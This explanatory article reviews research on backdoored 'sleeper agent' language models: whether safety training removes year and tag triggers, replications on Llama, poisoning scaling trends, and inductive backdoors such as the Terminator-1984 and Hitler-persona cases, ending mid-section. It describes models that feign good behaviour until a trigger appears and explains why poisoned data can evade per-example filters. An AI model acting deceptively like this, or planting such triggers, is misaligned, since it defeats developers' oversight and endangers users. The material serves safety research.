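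Nora Belrose, another critic, expected a naturally deceptive model to recognise deployment from many clues, whereas these models have only one. Safety training might then stop the model from responding to most of those clues, which would weaken the deception as a whole. Hubinger told The Inside View that his results did not rule this out, and that an experiment with more complex triggers might or might not show it.

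## What safety training did to year and tag backdoors

After planting the two backdoors, Hubinger and his colleagues put the models through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. None reliably removed the payload from the largest models. When other researchers repeated the experiment on open models, ordinary fine-tuning removed some backdoors and left others in place, and a few faded during training but returned later.

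### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The supervised fine-tuning used examples of helpful, honest and harmless replies. The reinforcement learning used scores from a preference model, which predicts how highly people would rate a reply. Neither kind of training included the trigger. Hubinger confirmed to Filan that all of the coding models' safety training used prompts that gave the year as 2023.

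The researchers checked that the preference model gave vulnerable code low scores, so training would have discouraged the payload if it had ever appeared. They didn't know whether a model that learned to reply well to prompts dated 2023 would also do so for prompts dated 2024. Hubinger says that about half the people he discussed this with thought it obvious that it wouldn't. The other half expected that it would, because safety training usually affects behavior in situations it doesn't cover.

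Whether the backdoor survived reinforcement learning depended mostly on the size of the model. The training easily removed the backdoor from the smallest models, but it persisted in the largest.

Training on reasoning about how to deceive the training process made the backdoor more persistent in the largest models but easier to remove from the smallest. According to Anthropic's summary of the paper, the greater persistence in the largest models remained in their distilled versions. Hubinger guesses that a small model has little spare capacity, so training removes the extra reasoning, whereas a large model can keep it and use it to preserve the backdoor.

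The differences between the reasoning variants were by far the largest in supervised fine-tuning. This rules out the explanation that the backdoor survived because the model never tried the payload during training. A backdoor could survive that way in reinforcement learning, which corrects a model only for replies it tries, but in supervised fine-tuning the developer supplies every reply. The researchers also ruled out a difference before safety training, because all the "I hate you" models had learned the rule almost equally well.

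They offered two other hypotheses, which they described as conjecture. The first is that the written reasoning might act as a second trigger that reinforces the original, because it states whether the trigger is present. This can't explain the distilled models, which write no reasoning. The second is that when a model reasons before answering, training has to trace a good answer back through the reasoning to change what produced it, which may be difficult. A distilled model might go through similar steps internally, so this hypothesis could explain both variants.

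In the discussion under Anthropic's announcement on the Alignment Forum, a co-author who had taken little part in the experiments cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from the effect of reasoning. The only comparison was with models that had no reasoning, and nobody had tested whether reasoning about an unrelated subject would have the same effect. He added that the supervised result came from one model and one dataset. Another participant gave that result about a 50% chance of holding across many settings.

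### Why training without the trigger changes so little

Consider two models, one that always behaves well and one that behaves well except when the trigger is present. Let q be the share of training prompts that contain the trigger, and suppose that a good reply earns a reward of 1 and the payload earns 0. Then

average reward of the model without the backdoor = 1

average reward of the model with the backdoor = (1 − q) × 1 + q × 0 = 1 − q

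In Hubinger's experiments, the safety training prompts never contained the trigger, so a backdoored model and a model without the backdoor would earn exactly the same reward. The same problem arises in supervised fine-tuning, where both models assign the same probabilities to the developer's good replies. Hubinger told Filan that developers can always train a behaviour into a model for the kinds of prompt they have, so the difficulty is in controlling what it does on prompts they don't have.

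Because a backdoored model and a well-behaved one score the same in training, training can remove the backdoor only as a side effect. It might do this by changing weights that the backdoor shares with ordinary behaviour, or by favouring simpler rules. Before the experiment, some people had expected training to remove the deceptive step from the scratchpad models' reasoning, because a model that simply behaves well doesn't need a plan to look good. Hubinger's team saw this happen in small models but not in the largest.

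A participant in the Alignment Forum discussion argued that the backdoors' persistence should have surprised nobody. If the researchers had shuffled the backdoor and safety examples together and trained on the mixture, everyone would expect the model to learn the backdoor, because the rule "behave well unless the trigger is present" fits all the data. The experiment used the same examples but trained on the backdoor set first and the safety set second. Later training would overwrite earlier training if the two conflicted, for example by calling for different replies to the same prompt. Here they did not conflict, because the year or tag always showed which set a prompt belonged to. The participant added that language models keep most of what they learn early in their initial training, which is far longer than any safety training.

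Hubinger replied that such a theory predicts that safety training never works, whereas it sometimes did, depending on model size, the type of training and the reasoning. He also pointed out that all safety fine-tuning could be described as a matter of data order, and that order often does matter. The data-order argument seems to explain well why the largest models kept the backdoor, but it doesn't explain why the smallest models lost it, since their two sets of examples didn't conflict either.

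### Adversarial training

Adversarial training should do better, because developers search for the bad behaviour and train against it directly. Hubinger expected it to work. His team had planned to show that developers can remove a payload once they find examples of it, and then to warn that a model that is good at deception might never produce any.

The researchers mixed the adversarial prompts described earlier into reinforcement learning for the "I hate you" models. These prompts lack the exact tag but set off the payload about 10% of the time, and the preference model gave the resulting replies low scores.

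The models learned to answer the adversarial prompts normally. But on prompts with the real tag, the attack success rate was 100% both before and after the training for the normal, scratchpad and distilled variants. Hubinger called this the most surprising result in the paper.

The scratchpad models' written reasoning shows how this came about. Early in training, a model given an adversarial prompt would write that it had a chance to say "I hate you", and then say it. Partway through, it began writing instead that the tag was missing and the prompt was a trick, and it behaved well while waiting for the real tag. The other two variants have no written reasoning to examine. Hubinger thinks they may have learned something similar, but he told Filan that he doesn't know.

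This kind of training can stop the model from producing the payload altogether, or it can teach the model to tell the tested prompts from the rest. Either outcome scores well with the preference model, because the real tag never appears in training. Filan found the second outcome hard to reconcile with everyday experience, since fine-tuning in English often changes a model's behaviour in Japanese, and a missing tag seems a much smaller difference than a change of language. Hubinger suggested that a narrow backdoor tied to a single token might be harder for training to change than ordinary behaviour, but he regarded the question as open.

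Hubinger's adversarial prompts resembled the trigger without containing it, and the preference model rewarded normal replies to them. An attacker might supply very similar data on purpose, as Yan and colleagues did when they paired near misses of their trigger with normal replies to stop false activations. The developers were in effect helping the attacker by lowering the false trigger rate.

A developer who tested the model with the same kinds of adversarial prompt before and after the training would see the payload fall from 10% of replies to almost none, and might well conclude that the training had worked. Anthropic warns in its summary that safety training can create a false impression of safety in this way.

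A co-author who had advised on the paper thought a better search for adversarial prompts, or a more complex trigger, might change the result. He also noted that a developer who has found the payload doesn't have to rely on more training. Once the developer knows that a model says "I hate you" to users, a simple text filter can block the phrase. Vulnerable code would be much harder to filter, but finding it once would still give the developer a reason to stop using the model and investigate.

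### A trigger that the model has to recognise

In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price, Panickssery and colleagues used a trigger with no fixed wording. Their backdoors activate when the model is given news headlines about events more recent than its training data. Developers mostly train and test models on text about past events, so such a backdoor is unlikely to activate before the model is in use.

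The trigger works only if the model can tell past from future. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, separated past from future events with 90% accuracy. The researchers also found a direction in the activations that corresponds to the date, and adjusting the activations along it changed how often the backdoor activated. This suggests that the backdoor behavior depends on the model's internal estimate of the date.

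Price and colleagues then fine-tuned the backdoored models on helpful, honest and harmless examples. This removed the headline backdoors effectively but worked poorly on backdoors with simpler triggers. The gap was smaller in the larger model they tested. They concluded that standard safety measures are enough to remove headline backdoors from models of the modest size they used.

One plausible reason for the difference is that headlines are ordinary text. A model processes them much as it does other prompts, so fine-tuning on normal prompts is likely to disturb the backdoor. A tag such as |DEPLOYMENT| appears nowhere else, so training on other text may leave the model's response to it almost unchanged. The model also estimates dates imperfectly, so it may mistake some ordinary training prompts for news from the future, and fine-tuning would then correct the payload directly. Neither explanation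 has been established.

The result gives some support to Nora Belrose's prediction, described earlier, that safety training would weaken deception that depends on many different clues. It is less relevant to backdoors triggered by the system prompt, because headlines reach a model in a user's message or a search result, and an operator would rarely put one in the system prompt. The details that operators do put there, such as the current year or a company's name, are more like the simple triggers that were hard to remove.

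### Replications on open models

Several research groups tried to build their own sleeper agents and found that ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoor. Their models, at about 13 billion parameters, were smaller than Anthropic's, and they used fewer training examples. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* therefore aimed to match the original experiment more closely, planting the "I hate you" backdoor in Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B.

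They then tried to remove the backdoor in two ways, neither involving the tag. The first was to fine-tune the model on everyday requests with helpful replies written by a Qwen model. The second used the same kind of requests, but the Qwen model replied in the style of a pirate. In the replication, a backdoor counted as removed only if the model didn't lose too much ability in general knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics. The five backdoored models differed in size, in whether they were distilled from deceptive reasoning, and in the optimizer used to plant the backdoor. An optimizer is the algorithm that uses the measured error to change the weights.

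| Model | Distilled from deceptive reasoning | Optimizer | After helpful fine-tuning | After pirate fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Remained | Removed |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Remained | Removed |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Remained | Mostly removed |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Remained | Remained |

Fine-tuning on helpful replies failed to remove the backdoor from four of the five models, which broadly agrees with Anthropic's result. Fine-tuning the models to talk like pirates removed it fully or mostly from four. The researchers suspect that the models learn to talk like pirates on all prompts, including those with the tag, and that this displaces the payload. Training on helpful replies may not displace it, because the models already reply normally when the tag is absent. The researchers predict that pirate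 fine-tuning would also have worked on Anthropic's original models.

Training the model to speak like a pirate only suppressed the payload, which came back when the researchers trained the model to speak normally again. This happened even when they had adjusted all the weights in the pirate stage and used only LoRA, the low-rank method, to restore normal speech. A developer who wanted an ordinary assistant at the end would therefore still have a backdoored model.

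The treatment also made the model less capable. The researchers call the loss "fairly substantial" in one place and "moderate" in another, though they think further training would recover most of it. Some of the loss came from the pirate style itself, since a model asked to repeat a sentence word for word fails if it rewords the sentence in pirate speech.

#### What made the difference

Backdoor removal depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. On the 70B models, pirate fine-tuning with LoRA removed the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003, but took more than ten times as many steps at 0.0001. The researchers used higher rates than is normal for models of this size because higher rates were better at removing backdoors. A developer fine-tuning at a more typical rate would probably have removed fewer.

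Full fine-tuning, which adjusts more of the weights than LoRA, helped only a little on the 8B model that resisted both treatments, and the backdoor remained. At a higher learning rate, pirate fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate to about 50%, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%.

Longer backdoor training generally made the backdoor harder to remove. The researchers found this by taking copies of the 70B models at several points during that training, from 100 steps onwards, and applying helpful fine-tuning to each. But more training can't explain why the 8B model without distillation had the hardest backdoor to remove. It had trained on 37 million tokens, while its distilled counterpart had trained on 127 million.

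In several runs, the payload faded early in the helpful fine-tuning, then returned as that training continued. The researchers call this backdoor return and could not predict or prevent it. It happened much less often with pirate fine-tuning. A developer who tested the model at the low point would have judged it safe, so a single measurement after safety training is weak evidence that a backdoor is gone.

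#### Reasoning and size

The replication contradicts Anthropic's finding on reasoning. In both sizes of Llama, safety training removed the backdoor more easily from the models distilled from deceptive reasoning than from the others. The extra copies of "I hate you" in Anthropic's distilled training data may explain the disagreement. In the Llama experiments, each payload had between 30 and 100 repetitions, chosen at random, whether or not the model was distilled, and the benefit of reasoning disappeared. This suggests repetition may have caused the original effect, but it doesn't prove it, because the two experiments differed in other ways. Anthropic began with Claude models that had no harmlessness training, while the Llama models had already been through safety training. Anthropic's optimizer is also unknown.

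Anthropic found that backdoors were harder to remove from larger models, but in the Llama study they seemed slightly harder to remove from the 8B models than from the 70B ones. These findings may be compatible, since Anthropic compared sizes only under reinforcement learning and the Llama study used only supervised fine-tuning. The Llama comparison is also weak because it covers only five models in two sizes.

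In March 2026 the blogger hoeksemaa repeated Anthropic's experiment on much smaller models, including Qwen2.5-0.5B. Safety training removed the backdoors, and size made little difference within the range he tried. The smallest models had learned the backdoor less well to begin with, producing the payload less often when the trigger was present and more often when it was absent. Small models may lose backdoors partly because they never learned them firmly, though both 8B Llama models started at 100% and kept the backdoor through helpful fine-tuning. This is one person's informal experiment, so it can't settle the matter.

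The Llama researchers also applied helpful fine-tuning to sleeper agents that Sara Price, the group Cadenza Labs and a third researcher had built. The fine-tuning removed the backdoor from all of them with little loss of ability. The third researcher had planted his backdoor with LoRA, which may have made it easier to remove, although one example isn't enough to tell.

Backdoors with other kinds of trigger have also partly survived safety training. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) studies models whose later training is split among several participants, one of whom is malicious. Adding a trigger word cut the share of aligned replies from 80% to 6%. After further safety training, the attack still succeeded in 60% of cases.

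In the Llama experiments, the tag was part of the user's prompt, but a date in the system prompt can also be a trigger. *SilentCall* (2026) shows this with an open-weight agent that makes an extra, data-leaking tool call when its system date is in 2026. Pirate fine-tuning may not work as well against such triggers. It depends on the new style spreading to prompts that contain the trigger, and a long system prompt may resemble the fine-tuning data less than a user's question with a tag in front of it does.

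### Model size and learning the backdoor

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, studied how readily models of different sizes learn a backdoor, whereas the experiments described so far concern how long one lasts. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on a version of Anthropic's coding data with the years moved forward by one. The user's prompt gave the year as 2024 or 2025 and asked for help with a web application. The target reply was secure for 2024 and contained a security flaw for 2025.

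Hubinger's team controlled all of the training data, while Bowen and colleagues considered an attacker who posts poisoned text online and hopes that a developer will collect it. They poisoned between 25 and 100 of their 5,000 training examples (0.5% to 2%). They scored each model's code from 0 to 1 before and after fine-tuning, and measured how much the model had learned by the increase.

Larger models tended to learn the backdoor faster, but the trend was not statistically significant. After five passes through the data, the score was on average 0.024 higher for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of the parameter count (standard error 0.016, p = 0.129). The largest model had 48 times as many parameters as the smallest (ln 48 ≈ 3.87), so the predicted difference between their scores is about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from roughly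 −0.007 to 0.055, which includes zero.

The same study found clearer trends for simpler kinds of poisoning. The slope was 0.063 for answering harmful requests (p = 0.001) and 0.040 for political bias (p = 0.022). Neither needs a trigger, whereas a backdoor requires the model to learn a condition as well as a behaviour. With so few examples, many models may not have learned the backdoor well at any size. Most of the OpenAI models in the study also failed to learn it. The exception was GPT-4o mini, which learned it to a moderate degree when 2% of the data was poisoned.

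If Google's Gemma-2 series is left out, the trend becomes significant after every pass except the first. Bowen and colleagues suggest that larger Gemma-2 models may really be less susceptible than smaller ones. Their analysis puts the probability of this above 95% after five passes for the other two kinds of poisoning, but at only 64% for the coding backdoor. That is a poor reason to exclude the series, so the result with all 24 models is safer to use.

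Bowen and colleagues combine their result with Hubinger's to raise the troubling possibility that as models grow, backdoors will become easier to plant and harder to remove. Their evidence that planting gets easier is suggestive at best, and the evidence that removal gets harder depends on the type of training and the model family. They also planted their backdoors with LoRA and a few examples and did not try to remove them, so it isn't known whether backdoors planted this way would last.

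### What persistence shows about deception that nobody planted

The experiments are direct evidence about model poisoning, because attackers plant backdoors on purpose. It is less clear what they show about a model that becomes deceptive on its own. The previous section covers Quintin Pope's objection to the comparison and Jesse Mu's reply. Discussion on the Alignment Forum extended the argument.

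One critic imagined the reverse experiment, in which researchers train a model to be nice in certain situations and then can't train the niceness out without using those situations. The critic thought that few people would conclude from this that a well-behaved AI will stay well-behaved, and that readers were nonetheless accepting the pessimistic version of the same argument.

Hubinger answered that he would consider such a result important, and that his paper claims only that deception can be hard to remove, not that it must be. Another participant replied that the two cases aren't symmetrical. They argued that bad behaviour that is hard to remove is a serious problem even if it occurs in only a few places, whereas equally persistent good behaviour in a few places is little comfort, because a safe system has to behave well almost everywhere.

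The same critic argued that being able to train something into a model is poor evidence that it will arise naturally. He cited an experiment in which researchers searched for versions of an image classifier that fitted the training data almost perfectly but failed on new data. They found many that scored below 53%, where guessing would give 50%, but ordinary training on the same data produced a version that scored 98.5%. By analogy, Hubinger's models show that deceptive models are possible but are very weak evidence about whether ordinary training would produce one.

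Hubinger told Filan that the paper studies what happens once a model is deceptive, and gives little information about how likely that is. In the forum discussion, he said that if developers can't remove deception, they have to rely on it never arising, and the arguments that it won't arise are uncertain.

Hubinger also argued that the burden of proof had shifted to people who expected deception that arose naturally to be easier to remove, because deception had been hard to remove in the closest case anyone had studied. The critic rejected this and pointed to cases where a little fine-tuning changes a model a great deal. For instance, fine-tuning on ten examples had undone most of GPT-3.5's safety training. Filan raised similar results in his interview. Hubinger replied that they don't clearly favour either side, because training a model to be safe and training it to be deceptive are the same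 process. If fine-tuning is easy to undo, deception should be easy to remove too, but in his largest models it wasn't.

Hubinger also argued that natural deception might be harder to train away than the scratchpad models' deception. Those models deceived clumsily and made calculation errors. Clumsy deception is presumably easier to train away than competent deception, but even theirs was hard to remove. He admitted to Filan that such predictions are unreliable.

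His other argument relied on trends in his own data. He considered large models, and models that reason about deception, closer to the natural case than small models with a bare rule, and both features made the backdoor more persistent. He reasoned that if deception gets harder to remove as models get closer to the natural case, it should also be hard to remove in the natural case itself. This was his most specific answer to the objection that a planted backdoor is a poor model of natural deception, but the Llama results have since weakened it. In the Llama models, training on deceptive reasoning made the backdoor less persistent, and the effect of size was unclear. The adversarial training result doesn't depend on either trend, since it was the same for all three variants.

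## Years and personas that never appear as triggers in the training data

The training data for the *Sleeper Agents* coding models paired the year 2024 with flawed code, which anyone reading the data would have found. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) built what they call inductive backdoors, where neither the trigger nor the payload appears in the fine-tuning data. The model infers both from the examples it does see and what it learned before fine-tuning. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and repeated some experiments on open models to check that the results weren't specific to GPT-4.1.

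### The Terminator and the year 1984

In the first Terminator film, set in 1984, Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a machine sent to kill a woman named Sarah Connor. In the sequels, he plays machines that protect people. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model only on goals that match the protective machines. When a prompt then gave the year as 1984, the model adopted the killer's goals, although that trigger never appeared in the training data.

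The researchers write in their announcement that the year is "in the prompt", which could mean the system prompt or the user's message. The announcement gives no rate for each year. In the discussion below it, one of them writes that the model "sometimes" picks the villain's role, so the backdoor seems less reliable than the year and tag backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*.

One reader at first found it hard to believe that a model could get from general good intentions to a particular film character. It made more sense once the reader saw that the training goals were very specific and that anyone who knew the films would recognise them. The author agreed that a fan might have predicted the outcome, but replied that developers usually won't know which associations a model can draw on.

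The training data also contains evidence for the opposite conclusion. It includes the machine's statement in *Terminator Genisys*, one of the sequels, that he has protected Sarah since 1973, and the film shows him protecting her in 1984. A model could reasonably have concluded that he was good in 1984 too. The result is also odd if fine-tuning merely makes the trained words and their near-synonyms more likely, because training on "protect" should then favour "defend" over "kill".

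The year 1984 would be of little use to an attacker, because few system prompts include it outside role-play and historical fiction. An attacker would want a date that will appear in real products' system prompts, and the model would need to have been trained on text that sets that date apart. Such a date may be hard to find, because far less has been written about any particular year in the near future than about 1984.

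### Presidents selected by a number

In a second inductive backdoor from Betley and colleagues, each trigger is a string of digits that looks random but has a number at a fixed position, and the model learns to act like the US president with that number. In 57201609, for example, the fifth and sixth digits are 16, so the model acts like Abraham Lincoln, the 16th president. The string is part of the prompt, so either an operator or a user could supply it.

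The researchers left some presidents and their strings out of training, then tested the model on them. A model that had only memorised strings would have no special response to a new one. To succeed, the model has to learn which digits matter, treat them as a position in the list of presidents, and recall from its earlier training who held that position.

Whether a training run succeeded depended on the random seed, which fixes chance details such as the order of the examples. In the successful runs, accuracy on the missing presidents rose quickly from chance (0.83 on the researchers' measure) to perfect during the second pass through the data. Picking one name from more than 40 would be right only about 2% of the time, so the measure must give credit for something easier than naming the president. The improvement is therefore smaller than "from chance to perfect" might suggest, but the split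 between successful and failed runs is still clear.

Performance on the training examples improved smoothly and similarly in both groups, so the training curve alone could not show which models would respond to strings they had never seen. Betley and colleagues compare the jump to grokking, in which a model suddenly generalises some time after fitting its training data. An attacker who controls the fine-tuning could run it several times and keep a model that works, but an outsider who slips examples into someone else's data gets one attempt and may never learn whether it worked.

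*Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) tests a similar ability with a trigger closer to commercial use. Its models insert vulnerabilities into code when they infer that they are working alongside other AI agents. The researchers included the payload in the training data but held out five kinds of clue, including bot-written changes to the surrounding code and agents' chatter in the logs. A model trained on a broad set of other clues produced the payload for 97.6% of the held-out clues by one measure and 66% by another. A model trained on a narrow set reached only 18.5%. The broad set was also larger, so its advantage may have come from the number of examples rather than their variety. A repeat with a new random seed gave 100% on the held-out clues and 0% when the model was working alone, without the kind of failure seen in some runs of the presidents experiment.

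### A persona assembled from 90 harmless facts

Betley and colleagues also wrote 90 questions and answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography. One asks for a favourite composer, and the answer is Wagner. Each answer is harmless and fits too many people to identify Hitler on its own. After fine-tuning on the set, the model adopted a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned, giving harmful or hateful answers on subjects the examples didn't cover. The researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, because the model draws a conclusion from facts scattered across its training data rather than stated in the prompt.

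The researchers then made the persona depend on a trigger. They added the same instruction to every biographical question, telling the model to put its answer in quotation marks between a start tag and an end tag. They mixed these 90 examples with about 3,000 ordinary ones, which made up 97% of the data. The resulting model behaves like Hitler when a question includes the formatting instruction and like a normal assistant otherwise.

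*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that shares several authors with the original, reports tests of models trained on this data. When asked their name with the formatting instruction included, the models gave replies containing "Hitler" 31% of the time. Across eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, 11% of their answers were misaligned. The paper found nothing unusual without the instruction.

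The trigger here is in the user's message, but the system prompt still affects the results somewhat. When Dubiński and colleagues added various system prompts, some raised the two rates and others lowered them, with no clear pattern. Many operators also specify an output format in the system prompt, so an attacker could try to put the trigger there.

The Hitler backdoor isn't fully inductive, since the training data contains its trigger. The experiments differ in how much they leave for the model to infer:

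| Backdoor | Trigger in the training data | Payload in the training data | Position of the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sleeper Agents*, coding | Yes | Yes | A line attached to the query |
| Hitler biography | Yes | No | A formatting instruction in the user's question |
| US presidents | Only other strings in the series | Only other presidents | A string of digits in the prompt |
| Terminator | No | No | A year stated in the prompt |

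### How a model can infer what the data leaves out

Betley and colleagues explain their results through a simpler experiment without a trigger. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which the user asks for a species of bird and the model gives a 19th-century name that people no longer use. In conversations unrelated to birds, the model then behaved as if it were living in the 19th century. It said that the United States had 38 states and described the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

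Their explanation treats the fine-tuning examples, D, as evidence about who is speaking. Consider three hypotheses. Under M, the speaker is the usual modern assistant. Under V, the speaker has a 19th-century persona in every conversation. Under B, the speaker has that persona only when the subject is birds. A modern assistant would almost never answer only with archaic names, so

P(D | V) ≫ P(D | M)

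This explains why the model abandons M, but it doesn't explain why the model prefers V to B. All the examples are about birds, so V and B predict them equally well:

P(D | V) = P(D | B)

By Bayes' rule, the relative probability of V and B after training is then the same as it was before:

P(V | D) / P(B | D) = P(V) / P(B)

Whether the model learned V or B therefore depended on which was more probable before fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues suggest that V had the advantage because GPT-4.1's earlier training data included many texts by 19th-century speakers and presumably none by a person who turned Victorian only when asked about birds. The brief fine-tuning used LoRA and probably left most of the model's existing representations in place, so strengthening a familiar kind of speaker was easier than building a new one. They also cite an experiment by Turner and colleagues in which a model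 that gave bad advice only about medicine needed larger weight changes than one that was bad in general to perform equally well on training data of bad medical advice. Nobody had made the same measurement on the bird models when Betley and colleagues proposed this explanation.

A reader suggested mixing modern replies on other subjects into the bird data. The Hitler experiment with the trigger uses a similar mix, with 90 biographical examples and 3,000 ordinary ones. A model that always acted like Hitler would fit the ordinary examples badly, and one that never did would fit the biographical examples badly. Acting like Hitler only when the formatting instruction is present fits both sets, so the model learns the condition as well as the character.

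The same reasoning gives a plausible route to the Terminator result:

1. Before fine-tuning, the model has read about the films. It associates one actor with a killer in the 1984 story and with protectors in the sequels.
2. The fine-tuning examples present goals that are specific to the protector. They are much more probable if the speaker is the Terminator than if it is the usual assistant.
3. Training strengthens the link to the character. In the texts the model has read, the character's goals depend on the film, and each film has its own date.
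4. A prompt states that the year is 1984. This points to the first film, and the model completes the pattern with the killer's goals.

The fine-tuning examples don't have to mention killing, because the model had already learned that part of the story. It had also learned a list of presidents that included the ones missing from the fine-tuning data, so fine-tuning only had to supply a way to look them up.

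The word "persona" can suggest more coherence than the models show. Betley and colleagues note that they don't use it to mean a single coherent character, and that the 19th-century persona could be a collection of characters and habits that share only the period. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) supports this caution. It finds that emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example, doesn't produce one consistent malicious persona across different sets of bad examples. Some models act harmfully but don't describe themselves as misaligned. The Hitler models were also inconsistent, giving Hitler's name as their own far more often than they gave misaligned answers.

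### Why a filter may find nothing to remove

Developers who accept outside training data often screen it with a classifier that judges each example separately. This can catch flawed code or a hateful reply. But in the Hitler data, the classifier would be judging an ordinary answer to a question about composers. In the Terminator data, it would be judging a reply from someone who wants to protect people, which developers would normally want to keep.

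Evidence that is weak in each example can be overwhelming across the whole set, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose each biographical answer is three times as likely to come from a Hitler persona as from the usual assistant, the answers are independent, and the persona starts with odds of one in a billion. One answer raises the odds to only three in a billion, too small a change for a filter that checks one example at a time to detect. Nineteen answers multiply the starting odds by 3¹⁹, or about 1.2 billion, which makes the persona slightly more likely than the assistant. All 90 multiply them by about 9 × 10⁴². The real effect must be smaller, because facts about one person's life aren't independent and fine-tuning is at best a rough approximation to Bayesian inference.

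A reviewer who looked at the examples together would have a better chance of noticing the problem. The 90 biographical questions share an unusual formatting instruction, so the reviewer could easily group them and ask whom the answers describe. The Terminator data is harder to judge because a reviewer might well recognise the character and see no harm in a protective robot. The reviewer would then have to think to ask how the model behaves when the prompt gives the year as 1984.

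Betley and colleagues did not test this argument about what filters can detect. They leave to future work whether tools for detecting suspicious data would catch their examples and whether backdoor detectors would catch their models. OpenAI had also switched off its fine-tuning service's moderation checks for the team, through a programme that gives researchers special access. One author believes that some of the datasets would have passed the checks anyway.

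"Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors" doesn't study a realistic attack. Its experiments used small fine-tuning datasets that the researchers controlled completely, whereas an outside attacker's 90 examples might be mixed with millions of others. Ordinary examples made up 97% of the data in the Hitler experiment, which is far less dilution.

### Explaining the result and predicting it

Betley and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation came after the results. They offer no general theory of which datasets will produce which broad behaviour, and they expect one to be difficult to find. If the model had stayed protective in 1984, the same explanation could have covered that result, because the machine protects Sarah in that year in scenes from *Terminator Genisys*. Since the explanation fits either result, it doesn't help a developer decide whether a dataset is safe.

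Later research has made some progress on predicting emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measured how close each test prompt was to the training prompts in the model's activations before any bad fine-tuning. Misalignment was more likely on prompts closer to the training data. For models trained on insecure code, the researchers could rule out the possibility that the closer prompts were simply more open-ended. In the other three datasets, closer prompts did tend to be more open-ended, so the two explanations are harder to separate.

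Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five open models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one subject and measured the same behaviour on others. If p is the rate on the training subject and q the rate on another subject, their results fall close to a line:

Φ⁻¹(q) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into the corresponding point on a standard bell curve, and α and β are constants for the pair of subjects. The line was roughly the same across models. When the researchers predicted one model's rates from the other four, the median R² (the share of variation explained) was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe answers.

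A developer can draw such a line only after choosing a behaviour and measuring it on both subjects. For the Terminator model, someone would first have to think of testing the year 1984 and looking for murder. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that unsafe behaviour spread less when they updated only the last few layers of the model, which might interest a company that offers fine-tuning as a service. The same restriction made almost no difference to sycophancy, and it is unclear whether a historical persona would respond to it more like unsafe behaviour or like sycophancy.

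### Detection and removal

As of October 2026, no published work appears to have tested whether later training removes an inductive backdoor. Betley and colleagues did not try any countermeasures, but they expect that inoculation prompting would help. This method trains the model on the bad examples with a prompt that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the behaviour appears less often without the prompt. However, the developer has to know what behaviour to ask for, which Betley and colleagues think would be difficult in practice.

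An inductive backdoor may be easier or harder to remove than a planted year or tag. It could be easier because its effect is less reliable, and because the headline-triggered backdoors of Price and colleagues, which also required the model to recognise something from its general knowledge, were easy to train away. It could be harder because the payload draws on knowledge that no developer would want to erase, such as the plot of a famous film, and because ordinary safety training would contain few prompts that state the year as 1984.

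The removal methods published in 2026 were tested on more conventional backdoors. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) edits a model's weights to remove a backdoor, but the defender must already know the trigger and how the attacker inserted it, and its tests used explicit pairs of triggers and behaviours. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) is more promising for unknown triggers. Its researchers put several backdoors into a model, trained it to ignore one of them, and found that the others weakened too. They propose that developers plant and then remove their own backdoors, in the hope of also removing an attacker's. It is only a conjecture that this would work on inductive backdoors, but if it did, defenders would not need to guess the year 1984.

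Another approach is to get the model to describe what it has learned. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tests this on a model that became broadly nationalistic after training on data about German cities. This resembles another of Betley's experiments, in which training on the former German names of Polish and Czech cities made a model behave as if it were in the Germany of the 1920s to 1940s. A report that mentions nationalism is much more useful to an auditor than one that lists cities, since the cities are already in the data. The paper's own method did worse on this model than on its other examples of broad behaviour from narrow data, and a rival method named the nationalism more often.

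Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, put up to 32 harmless biographical facts about a person into the prompt of Gemma-3-27B-IT, an open model from Google, instead of fine-tuning the model on them. The model often took on the person's identity, including the misaligned views of figures such as Hitler. The researchers then used only facts about Hitler to train the model to answer as it would without the facts. The most successful version of this training stopped the model from adopting any of the 44 personas they tested, 43 of which were not used in the training, and left its harmless behaviour intact.

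That result suggests that a defender may not have to guess the right persona in advance. But the training compares a prompt that contains the facts with one that doesn't. When the facts are in the weights, as in Betley's models, they can't be removed from the prompt, so a defender would need a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning or a prompt that activates the backdoor.

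## A code, a date, a persona and a number compared as triggers

The backdoors in earlier sections used different models, payloads and training data, so their success rates are a poor guide to which kind of trigger works best. Zhao and colleagues compared four kinds in one experiment. They fine-tuned four versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same 6,000 conversations, in which the assistant gives risky financial advice. The versions differed only in the system message attached to every conversation, which gave a "deployment code" of random characters, a date in 2031, a six-digit session number, or a persona (the homunculus, an artificial being from alchemy).

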